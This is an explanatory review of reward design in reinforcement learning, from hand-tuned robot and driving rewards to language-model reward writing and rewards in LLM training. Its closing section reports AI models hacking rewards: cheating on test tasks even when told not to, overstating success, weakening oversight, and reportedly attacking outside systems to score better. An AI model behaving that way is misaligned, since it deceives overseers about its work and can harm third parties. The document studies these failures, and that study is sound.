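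To make the skeleton walk naturally, the same team added penalties for straight knees, crossed legs and feet that pointed the wrong way. They had also tried positive rewards, but the agent then worked towards what they called "fake rewards". With penalties only, an agent can do no better than avoid them all, so it earns no extra reward by repeating a movement.

Penalties are a sensible protection against loops, but they can rule out a good way of walking that the designer hadn't thought of. If they outweigh the other rewards, the agent can also gain by ending the episode early, because a skeleton that has fallen over stops receiving them. The team capped the added penalties at a total of 9 per step, which kept the reward between −11 and 10. An agent that walked badly could still receive a negative reward at each step, so the cap alone would not have removed the incentive to fall.

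*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* also shows an agent that came to rest between two flags when it received only one of the hand-written reward terms, because that term was highest there. According to the paper, designers very commonly adjust the reward after they have seen and understood such behaviour. The walking team and the kangaroo experimenters both did this, which is possible only when someone can recognise the wrong behaviour and retrain the agent.

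### Why these cases give no failure rate

A single case can disprove a general claim, and *CoastRunners* showed that an agent can score highly in a racing game without racing. But we can't tell from these cases how often such things happen, because people publish them for being surprising. OpenAI chose *CoastRunners* to illustrate a problem, and didn't report in its post how many other racing games had scores that worked well as rewards. It also described only one agent's behaviour, without comparing algorithms or reporting how many training runs ended in the lagoon.

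OpenAI Five shows that an agent can succeed despite a flawed reward, a case that a list of failures would miss. Its gold reward had the same kind of flaw as the bicycle's progress reward, since both rewarded gains without penalizing losses, yet the agent became the best *Dota 2* player in the world. Subtracting the enemy's rewards may have limited the effect of this flaw, or the opponents may have, because a team that collects gold for too long gives the other side time to win. OpenAI didn't test either explanation. A bug also gave an early version of the agent a large penalty whenever a hero reached level 25, and it still beat amateur teams.

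Observers can also mistake a useful strategy for a fault. Days before a public match in 2017, OpenAI's one-on-one agent began to lose a lot of health at the start of each game. The team considered going back to an earlier version, then realised that the agent was baiting its opponents into attacking. The agent did fail in other games, but the reward was not clearly the cause. Visitors at an event played over 1,000 games against it, and some won by making dozens of creeps chase them around the map until the agent's tower fell. OpenAI attributed these losses to situations very different from anything the agent had met in training.

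The details of a case also change as people retell it, sometimes in ways that suggest a different fault. In their 2024 paper, Forbes and colleagues write that the bicycle rode in small circles and earned its reward for moving near the goal. In Randløv and Alstrøm's own account, the circles were up to 100 metres across and surrounded the starting point. A reward for being near the goal and a reward for moving towards it need different repairs. The first encourages an agent to wait just outside the goal, while the second encourages it to keep circling, wherever it is.

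## Studies of how people and language models write rewards

The teams behind the walking skeleton and the kangaroo agent changed their rewards after watching their agents, and most designers seem to work this way. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 24 practitioners about their most recent reward function, and 92% had designed it by trial and error. Trial and error catches faults that show up in the agent's behaviour, but it can miss faults that appear only in other situations or with other learning algorithms.

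### Rewards for self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and studied ten of them in detail. Eight of the ten teams explained how they arrived at their reward. All eight started with a weighted sum of terms and adjusted it by trial and error until the agent drove satisfactorily. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end an episode. Without these details, a reader can't work out which policy is optimal.

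At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded particular ways of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking or staying in the same lane, as well as the results. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely were among these 13, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the task reward or discussed whether the shaping preserved the optimal policy.

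Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for reward functions. A reward function is faulty if it includes shaping that isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, ranks two outcomes in the opposite order to people, rewards risks that people wouldn't take, or has a loophole that trained agents keep finding. The other four checks only find warning signs: something people care about is missing, two terms count the same thing, the designer tuned the reward to make the agent perform better, or the published description is incomplete.

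The checks on ranking and risk need only arithmetic. The ranking check compares a car that drives well and then crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Knox and colleagues could estimate both returns for nine of the rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

The check on risk adds a successful drive. It asks how high the probability of success, p, must be for driving to be as good as staying parked:

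return when parked = p × return for success + (1 − p) × return for a crash

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with returns of 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. This reward correctly ranks the crash below staying parked. But driving has a higher expected return than staying parked whenever more than five drives in six succeed, because 0 = 10p − 50(1 − p) gives p = 5/6, where p is the probability of success. If a full drive is 10 km, five successful drives and one that ends halfway cover 55 km, so a car that crashes every 55 km earns the same average return as a parked one. To require 500,000 km between crashes, the designer would have to set the return for a crash to about −500,000.

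Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers crash. All nine rewards allow a higher crash rate than that, and the strictest allows a rate 2,000 times as high. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

One objection to a very large crash penalty is that it could teach an untrained agent never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start with a better policy, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its full value during training. The task reward would still express how much risk people accept.

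"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reports no blatant loopholes in the reward functions it reviewed, such as one that lets a car collect reward by driving in circles, and suggests that designers had probably removed them through trial and error. A designer is much less likely to notice that a reward tolerates too many crashes, because an agent that is still learning crashes often under any reward.

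### Rewards that suit one learner

A reward that a designer tunes by watching one agent may work only for that kind of agent. Booth and colleagues tested this in a version of the Hungry-Thirsty grid. They created 5,196 rewards by choosing each reward's four numbers from nine values between −1 and 1 and leaving out rewards that obviously favoured staying at the water. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward in each setting, then ranked the rewards by total steps without hunger during training.

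Changing a single setting produced an almost unrelated ranking of the rewards. The rankings for discount factors γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The rankings for two different learning rates had a correlation of 0.11. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 new runs per setting, agents trained on this reward averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger at γ = 0.8, but only about 13,000 at γ = 0.99.

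Booth and colleagues compared algorithms using 107 rewards that people had written in their second study. The rankings of these rewards under PPO and A2C, two related algorithms, had a correlation of 0.25. For the other five pairs of algorithms, the correlations were between −0.08 and 0.13. One reward led to 232,055 steps without hunger with DDQN, a variant of DQN, but only 107 with A2C. In 30 new runs with each algorithm, the figures were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was still significant, and some narrowing is normal after picking out an extreme result.

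These correlations may exaggerate the problem. Rankings based on averages of ten noisy runs are less reliable, and a different discount factor can change the optimal policy as well as how fast an agent learns. Most of the 5,196 rewards are also ones no designer would write, though the 107 handwritten rewards did little better.

If researchers tune a reward with a new algorithm and then test an older one on it, the comparison may be unfair, since the older one may do worse only because the reward doesn't suit it. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a training setting that can change with the learner.

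### Experts who misstate the task

In the second study, 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, had an hour to train the best Hungry-Thirsty agent they could. They chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and they knew how success would be measured. All but one participant used shaping, even though a reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been correct and every available algorithm could learn from it.

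For 16 of the 30 submitted rewards, the optimal policy failed the task in at least one layout of the grid. The optimal policy succeeded for 25 of the rewards when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners. The program picked a new layout at random for each training run, so a participant who did only a few runs could easily miss the problem.

Most participants (83%) ranked the four states from best to worst and assigned numbers to match. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and −1 for being both. Although each number looks reasonable, an agent can earn more by staying at the water and never eating. Drinking earns it 0.3 per step. If it goes to the food, it can eat for about ten steps before it becomes thirsty, earning 0.7 more per step than drinking, or about 7 more in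 total. It then has to walk back hungry and thirsty, earning 1.3 less per step than drinking. On the longest route, which takes nine steps, it loses 11.7, more than it gained by eating.

Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", but submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state.

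The participants also overfitted their rewards. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward that led to about 138,000 steps without hunger with DDQN in favour of one that led to about 1,000. The criterion is generous, since one algorithm is enough, and the final reward may have been the best one for the algorithm and settings the participant was using.

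*Leveraging Human Knowledge in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a more favourable picture of designers. It compared reward shaping with two other ways of giving an agent human knowledge, grouping states together and marking states as similar. In two of its experiments, both experts and non-experts found shaping the most intuitive of the three methods, and it also produced better agents. The two studies measured different things. People may know which states are promising, which helps an agent learn faster, and still fail to see which policy earns the most under the rewards they choose.

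### Rewarding an agent by hand

A person can watch the agent and reward or punish it after each action instead of writing a reward function. Knox and Stone introduced TAMER, a framework for this, in 2009. As Booth and colleagues note, Knox and Stone found in 2015 that non-experts who give this feedback are short-sighted too, judging the latest action and largely ignoring how the rewards will add up.

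An agent that maximises the total can exploit such feedback by going back and forth, as in the corridor, even if the person also punishes steps back. Suppose a person teaches a robot to walk to a door by giving 1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back. As a comment on each step, this makes sense. But when the robot is one step from the door, finishing earns 1, and no more reward follows. With γ = 0.9, stepping back and forward forever earns

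(−0.5 + 0.9 × 1) / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.1

so the robot never goes through the door. A robot with γ = 0 would consider only the next reward and finish, as the person intended. However, it would never accept a small loss now for a larger gain later, so it would depend on the person to judge every step correctly.

### Checking a reward against people's preferences

It is often easier for people to say which of two outcomes is better than to give each a number. Muslimani and colleagues use such comparisons to check a reward before any agent trains on it. Their measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, counts the pairs of outcomes that the reward and a person rank in the same order, subtracts the pairs they rank in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs. (The full formula also handles ties.)

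In the driving example, suppose a car succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the 0 for staying parked, but most people would leave this car parked. Adding this car to the other outcomes (certain success, staying parked and a certain crash) gives four outcomes and six pairs. The reward ranks five of these pairs the way most people would, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. In tasks that never end, adding a potential-based term doesn't change the coefficient if all the outcomes start from the same states.

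Muslimani and colleagues showed 11 practitioners an expert's ranking of 12 episodes and asked them to choose between pairs of rewards for the Hungry-Thirsty task on the expert's behalf. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they had only the rewards and the ranking, and 93% of the time when they also had the coefficient. The expert's ranking came from the task's measure of success, so the study doesn't show how well the coefficient works when people's preferences contain mistakes.

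In a later experiment by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. This time a person had supplied the preferences. All the participants could see the returns that their reward gave to pairs of landings, but only six saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five (p = 0.042). The standard error for the five was 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never. With so few people, one more good reward in that group would have roughly halved the difference. The coefficient didn't save much work. Participants who saw it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who didn't.

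### Language models as designers

Language models can do much of this trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the loop that most such systems use. A language model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions as short programs. The system checks that the programs run, trains an agent on each, and evaluates the agents. It then selects one or more rewards and gives the language model feedback, which the model uses to write the next set.

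Eureka, a system from 2024, made this approach widely known. In one run on a task where a robot arm presses a button, the language model wrote eight rewards, and the agents trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. Eureka kept the best reward and gave the model a record of how the value of each term in it had changed during training, so that the model could revise the terms. This search is a case of Singh and colleagues' optimal reward problem in which a language model proposes the candidate rewards.

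Eureka needs a score that measures how well each agent did. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, replaced the score with a model's judgement. The agents' task was to win races in *Gran Turismo 7* while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten rewards, the system trained agents on five of them, and a model that can interpret video compared every pair of agents. A person then commented on the winner.

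They compared the results with GT Sophy, an agent that had beaten top human players with a reward designed by experts. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time off the track or touching other cars than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. Each version of the system ran ten times.

| Agents trained per round | Who commented | Valid agents | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|
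| 5 | A person | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 1 | A person | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 5 | A language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The model's comparisons were fairly accurate. It agreed with human judges 74% of the time, and the judges agreed with each other 79% of the time. But without a person's comments, most of the final agents broke the limits, possibly because a comparison shows which of two agents is better, but not whether both are driving badly. All the comments came from one author and concerned a single car on a single track, so it is unclear how well other people's comments would work.

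The system used a version of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to choose which five rewards to train on. The coefficient probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 comparisons to predict the better agent clearly more often than chance, and each run collected at most 40.

### When generated rewards fail

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, found two recurring faults in the rewards that a language model writes for tasks with sparse rewards. The first was a small reward for a common action, which can add up to more than the reward for completing the task. In DoorKey, the grid task with a locked door, one generated reward gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. The second fault was a misunderstanding of the program, such as using the wrong number for an action. These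 errors disappeared when the prompt described the interface completely.

To repair such rewards, the researchers trained an agent briefly, checked for signs of problems and asked the language model for a revision, up to three times. For example, a high training reward with a low success rate triggered a warning about reward hacking. The table shows average success rates on two tasks, usually over ten runs.

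| Reward | DoorKey, 8 × 8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse task reward only | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Generated once | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised using training figures only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised using figures and a general list of faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised using figures, the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Written by a person | 100% | 29.2% |

Much of the improvement came from the general list of faults, which the model could have received at the start. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test, giving the model this list and a full description of the interface before it wrote its first reward. They tried three language models on both tasks. Revision raised the average success rate in five of the six cases, but none of the differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In two other tasks, agents did best without any shaping.

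The warnings could also do harm. Some simulated running tasks have no definition of success, so the program always recorded a success rate of 0. High rewards therefore triggered the warning about reward hacking in every round, and the language model removed terms that had been helping the agent.

### Comparing the methods

*A Bird's-Eye View* introduces BIRD, a benchmark for reward-writing methods published in October 2026. The paper compares six methods on simulated robot tasks, using the same language model to write the rewards and the same learning algorithm within each group of tasks. REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards and combines them, did best in three of the four groups. No other method was consistently better than the rest.

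They then tested 30 design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- evaluating the agent at the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward;
- giving the language model a summary of the results;
- scoring rewards by how often the agent succeeded;
- showing the language model its last four turns.

The other 26 had small or inconclusive effects. They included giving the model the environment's source code, advice on writing rewards, and feedback on each term of the reward, which is a central part of Eureka.

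Revising the rewards didn't make them more like those written by people. Most benchmarks come with a handwritten reference reward that the language model can't see. On ten robot-arm tasks, the developers used EPIC to measure how far each round's best reward was from the reference reward. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10. Rewards closer to the reference didn't train better agents either.

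### High scores for strange behaviour

In the BIRD study, two people judged from videos whether the trained agents completed the task and whether they did so naturally. Of 67 policies for making a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. Two policies that the developers wrote by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, earned about as much as those 9. The fault was therefore in the handwritten reference reward, and a better search for training rewards would not have fixed it.

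In another task, a robot had to scratch a simulated patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kN, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

Both raters were study authors, so they knew what the study was about, but they didn't know which method had produced each video. Their ratings agreed less on naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than on completion (0.83). They also gave the lowest naturalness score in 70 of 73 ratings of the humanoid tasks, so the result for the 9 policies doesn't show that higher-scoring agents behaved more strangely than others. The simulator measured the force on the patient's arm, so that measurement doesn't depend on the raters.

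For low-scoring agents, a language model that judged completion from the videos was about as close to the benchmark's score as the human raters were. For high-scoring agents, its average difference from the score was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. This could make it harder to improve agents that are already good using methods that rely on such a judge. Some of the difference may come from flaws in the benchmark, however, because a low rating for a humanoid hopping backwards is correct even though it differs from the score.

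## Changed rewards in the training of language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a decision problem. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model. The reward is usually 0 until the answer ends, and γ is usually 1.

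Nobody can write a formula for the helpfulness of an answer, so developers use a substitute as the reward, such as the score from a reward model or a rating from another language model. In mathematics and programming, the substitute is often the result of a program that compares the final answer with an answer key or runs tests on the code.

A checker also replaces the task reward, and it can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of correct answers written in a different form. Software tests tend instead to accept wrong solutions. For 28.5% of a sample of repair tasks, an automated search found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests.

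### The combined objective

Developers often add further terms to the replacement reward. With all the common ones included, training maximises the average, over the answers y that the model writes, of

R′(y) + λP(y) − cL(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

R′ is the score from the reward model or checker, P is partial credit for incomplete work, and L is the answer's length. The last term, the drift penalty, compares the answer's probability under the model in training, π(y), with its probability under the starting model, π₀(y). Its average is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. The numbers λ, c and β set the sizes of the added terms, and many systems omit some of these terms.

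All three added terms can change which policy is optimal. Suppose a correct solution gets a reward of 1 and each token subtracts 0.0001. A method that uses 4,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time averages 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. One that uses 1,000 tokens and is right 70% of the time averages 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so the optimal policy uses the shorter, less accurate method. A fixed length limit has a similar effect if answers over the limit score 0. Gupta and Joshi report that penalising such answers adds noise to the reward, and that leaving them out of training helped when the limit was short but not when it was long.

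Partial credit changes the optimum unless the program takes it back by the end of the attempt, as the theorem on potentials requires. The drift penalty changes the optimum in a different way, because it depends on the policy's own probabilities. If r(y) is the sum of the other terms, the best policy is

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy doesn't always give the answer with the highest score. It raises the probability of good answers, starting from wherever the original model had them. Adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the policy unchanged, but doubling the scores does not.

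Developers accept this because the penalty keeps the text fluent and keeps the model's answers close to the kind on which R′ is reliable. The second reason would not apply if R′ were perfect.

### A better reward under a drift penalty

If the penalty keeps the model close to its starting behaviour, the users' own reward may not be the best one to train on. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show this with a political question in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. The starting model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With a penalty weight of β = 1, training on those values raises the share of neutral answers only to 23%, and the average value to the user is 1.23. If the designer instead sets the rewards to 0 for the left-leaning answer and 3 for the neutral one, the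 neutral share rises to 69% and the average value to the user is 1.69.

This is another case of the optimal reward problem that Singh and colleagues posed, with the drift penalty in place of a short planning horizon. An unlimited reward for the neutral answer would do even better in the example, but it would remove the protection that the penalty gives. Wang and colleagues therefore restrict the reward to a range from 0 to B. They prove that, for each prompt, the best reward gives B to answers that the user values above a threshold and 0 to answers below it. The threshold equals the average value that the user ends up getting from the model. In the example it is 1.69, so the best rewards for B = 3 are 0 and 3.

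In an example with only two answers, the designer could get the same result by cutting β to a third of its value. The methods differ when the model has to answer many prompts. On a prompt where the user values the answers at 1 and 5, the smaller β would multiply the odds of the better answer by e¹² (about 160,000), while the threshold reward never multiplies them by more than e³ (about 20).

The proof assumes that the user's values are known. If they come from a reward model, an answer that the model wrongly scores just above the threshold receives the full B. The experiments used the new reward to steer fixed language models during generation, not to train them. With GPT-4 as the judge, the steered answers won or tied more than 66% of comparisons on average.

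### When all eight attempts fail

Many developers train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with each other. An attempt's advantage is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

and training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds and earns 1, its advantage is about 2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight succeed.

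On hard problems, every attempt fails in most groups. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, calculate that a model with a 5% chance of success gets no training signal from 66% of its groups of eight attempts, and one with a 1% chance gets none from 92%. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0 for 156 training steps. Partial credit gives failed attempts different scores, such as 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on how far they got, so the better ones have positive advantages again.

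Dividing by the standard deviation can give a small amount of partial credit as much weight as a success. If seven failed attempts score 0 and an eighth gets 0.01 of partial credit, the eighth has an advantage of about 2.6, as much as the successful attempt in the earlier group. Making λ small therefore does not limit the influence of partial credit in groups where no attempt succeeds, which early in training may be nearly all of them. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division, and then λ matters in those groups too.

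### A busier model that fixed no more bugs

Verma tried to train a 14-billion-parameter model to fix real software bugs, using about 280 tasks. The model ran commands in a sandbox and received a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise. In the first run, nearly every group of attempts received only zeros, and within about 30 training steps the model's outputs had shrunk to around four tokens.

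A later version added partial credit for actions such as running commands, producing output and changing the code. The attempts in a group no longer tied, and the run had a stable reward signal for the first time. After further changes, including a lower learning rate, training continued to step 146 without collapsing. But only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model repaired essentially no more bugs than at the start. Verma concludes that the partial credit led the model to make more edits and run more tests without getting closer to a repair. The reward for the soccer robot that vibrated against the ball had much the same fault.

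The figures fit this explanation imperfectly. If the model was rewarded for activity and became more active, the average reward should have risen, but it fell from 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181 at the end. Verma also names other causes, including the small number of tasks and a model too weak to repair whole projects. The version that introduced partial credit also changed the loss function, so one can't tell from the logs which change stabilised the signal.

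Verma's proposed solution is to train the weaker model without a reward. A stronger model would supply its own probabilities for every token of the weaker model's attempts, and the weaker model would learn to match them. Verma tested the method only on school-level mathematics, where the weaker model was already nearly as good as the stronger one.

### Rewards for steps of reasoning

Models can also get partial credit for the steps of a written solution. A process reward model scores each step, usually for correctness. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that adding up these scores, the obvious way to use them, made training collapse almost immediately. Steps that contained only thinking about the problem earned high scores, so the models learned to produce those steps without ever solving the problem.

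Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.6, and the third is a mistake. The sum is 1.8, and inserting another harmless step that scores 0.9 raises it to 2.7. A method that credits each step with the sum of the scores from that step onwards gives the mistake −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1, so a good step after a mistake can make the mistake's credit positive.

Cheng and colleagues use the lowest step score instead of the sum. In the example, the whole solution is worth −0.5, and padding can't raise that. The third step has the lowest score, so it and the two steps that led to it each get −0.5, and the fourth gets 0. To avoid rewriting the training program, which adds up the scores, they multiply each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores. At an extreme setting, only the lowest score counts. Developers had already been using the lowest step score to pick the best of many finished answers,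 so the change also made training consistent with that use.

Models trained on the minimum step score did about as well as models trained with a checker and needed 30% as many training steps. The best results came from also using a checker on a tenth of the problems. Models still exploited the scores, because a solution with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score. Cheng and colleagues observed models that answered in a single step or in none. They dealt with the single-step case by changing the baseline used to calculate advantages.

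### Potentials for agents

Neither the sum nor the minimum is potential-based. A step reward that is a difference of potentials would be safe, and several recent papers on language-model agents use that form. But the guarantee requires a final potential of 0, so these rewards add up to the same total for every attempt at a problem. GRPO subtracts this total along with the rest of the group's average, so eight failed attempts still tie. Such rewards therefore don't help methods that compare whole attempts, though they can help methods that learn from shorter stretches.

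To break the tie, a designer has to let the agent keep some of the potential. Hu and colleagues do this deliberately. They generated 1,170 computer tasks from hidden worlds in which every correct intermediate state is known, so a program can measure Φ, the share of the work an agent has completed. Undoing finished work lowers Φ, and commands that achieve nothing don't change it. The reward for a whole attempt is 1 for passing plus 0.25 times the final value of Φ.

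An attempt that passes earns 1.25, and one that fails earns at most 0.25. A strategy that passes less often can still earn more on average if its failed attempts complete more of the job. For example, a strategy that passes half the time and otherwise achieves nothing averages 0.625, while one that passes 45% of the time and otherwise leaves the job 80% done averages about 0.67. Training therefore favours the second strategy.

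Hu and colleagues compared rewards on a model with 9 billion parameters, tested on 18 tasks with five attempts each. Training on the final result alone left the average score at its starting value of 0.25. Rewarding changes in progress raised it to 0.29. Rewarding current progress at every turn also gave 0.29, but more attempts ran out of room before the agent submitted anything. With changes in progress, the model fully solved two of the tasks at least once, compared with one under each of the other rewards. The test therefore supports rewarding progress, but a difference of one task is weak evidence of which form of the reward is better.

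Other recent work leaves the strict form largely untested:

- *HarnessMDP* (2026) trains a controller that manages a fixed language model. It proves the guarantee for tasks graded at the end, then sets every potential to 0 in its experiments.
- *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) restates the conditions for the guarantee and uses a potential only as an experimental control.
- *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) compares attempts with a reference solution and keeps the final potential for attempts that fail, which gives them partial credit.
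- *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) states a theorem that its bonus for the quality of reasoning preserves the optimal policy. But the bonus for a whole response adds up to the score of the finished response, and since responses differ in that score, the bonus can change which one is best.

In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed redistributing the final score over the tokens of the answer. This also preserves the optimal policy if γ is 1, because the change to the reward is then a difference of potentials, where Φ is the total reward given so far and 0 at the end. Redistribution can help a model learn which tokens affected the score, but not when a checker gives every attempt 0, because there is then no score to redistribute.

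| Reward | Total over a whole attempt | Optimal policy preserved? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for each command or edit | Grows with activity | Not guaranteed |
| Sum of step scores | Grows with the number of well-scored steps | Not guaranteed |
| Lowest step score | The lowest score | Not guaranteed |
| Changes in progress, final potential kept | Depends on the final state | Not guaranteed |
| Changes in potential, final potential 0 | The same for every attempt | Yes |
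| Final score split over tokens | The final score, as before | Yes |

### Random rewards

In 2025 researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, with rewards unrelated to its answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy on the benchmark MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little or got worse, and most of the Qwen model's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

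Random rewards surprisingly have an effect, even though right and wrong answers get the same advantage on average. One explanation is clipping. GRPO limits how far a single update may move a token's probability, typically to about 20% either way. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the limits are 0.72 and 1.08. Since a probability can't exceed 1, clipping cuts off some of the random decreases but none of the increases. The model therefore drifts towards what it already tends to do. This model tended to reason in the style of computer code, which happened to help it answer correctly.

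*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that the model had seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while a Llama model managed 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, only correct rewards brought lasting gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorisation in a later Qwen model but not in Llama or OLMo. It also found a small gain on a less contaminated benchmark, where the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

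Researchers haven't settled why random rewards improve some models. Another study that Gupta and Joshi review reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, and argues that the effect of clipping is too small to explain them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random-reward training to find out what a model can already do.

Given this result, a higher benchmark score after training is weak evidence that the reward was good. A comparison with random rewards on problems newer than the model would be stronger evidence. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Cheng and colleagues' best model also started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and MATH-500 was one of its five tests. Their comparison between the sum and the minimum is more reliable than the absolute scores, because both used the same starting models.

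### Errors that a model can learn to use

A checker can be wrong often without doing much harm, provided its errors are random. If it accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones, a correct answer receives an average reward of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.1. This is the original reward multiplied by 0.6, plus 0.1, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The smaller scale matters when training also penalizes drift from the starting model, because the trained model then stays closer to it.

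Language models vary in how well they tolerate reversed rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed. Errors that depend on some feature of the answer are much more dangerous, because a model can learn to produce that feature. In a controlled arithmetic task, one such error lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

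Reward models also have faults of this kind. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research and advocacy organisation, describes a harmless case. OpenAI built a reward model to give its chatbot a "Nerdy" personality, and the model happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Several versions of the chatbot came to mention these creatures constantly.

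### Reward hacking in current models

Most of the recent evidence concerns models that work as agents and have to pass automated tests. On one task in 2025, the evaluation organisation METR found reward hacking in 80% of attempts. The rate was still 80% when the model was asked not to cheat, and it was 95% when the model was asked to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. In June 2026 the software company Cursor used another model to review successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a programming benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63% of them as known solutions that had been retrieved instead of worked out. In the most serious case in Rogero's review, OpenAI models attacked outside computer systems in July 2026, apparently to do better on their tests.

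These figures come from tests of models, usually on hard tasks, and some depend on another model's judgement. Cheating also occurs in ordinary use. The research organisation Transluce examined records of real programming sessions and judged nearly 2% to contain severe cases of overstating success or weakening oversight.

It is unclear whether more capable models hack rewards more often. Cursor found that they generally did, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found a similar pattern, except among Anthropic's Claude models. SpecBench, which uses long programming tasks, found less reward hacking in more capable models. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model on its software tasks. More capable models can exploit a test more easily, but they can also pass it honestly more easily, so the results may depend on how hard the tasks are for each model. One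 study in the review found that models which behaved well on standard tasks sometimes began to cheat on harder versions. Rogero finds clearer evidence that the methods of reward hacking become more sophisticated as models improve.

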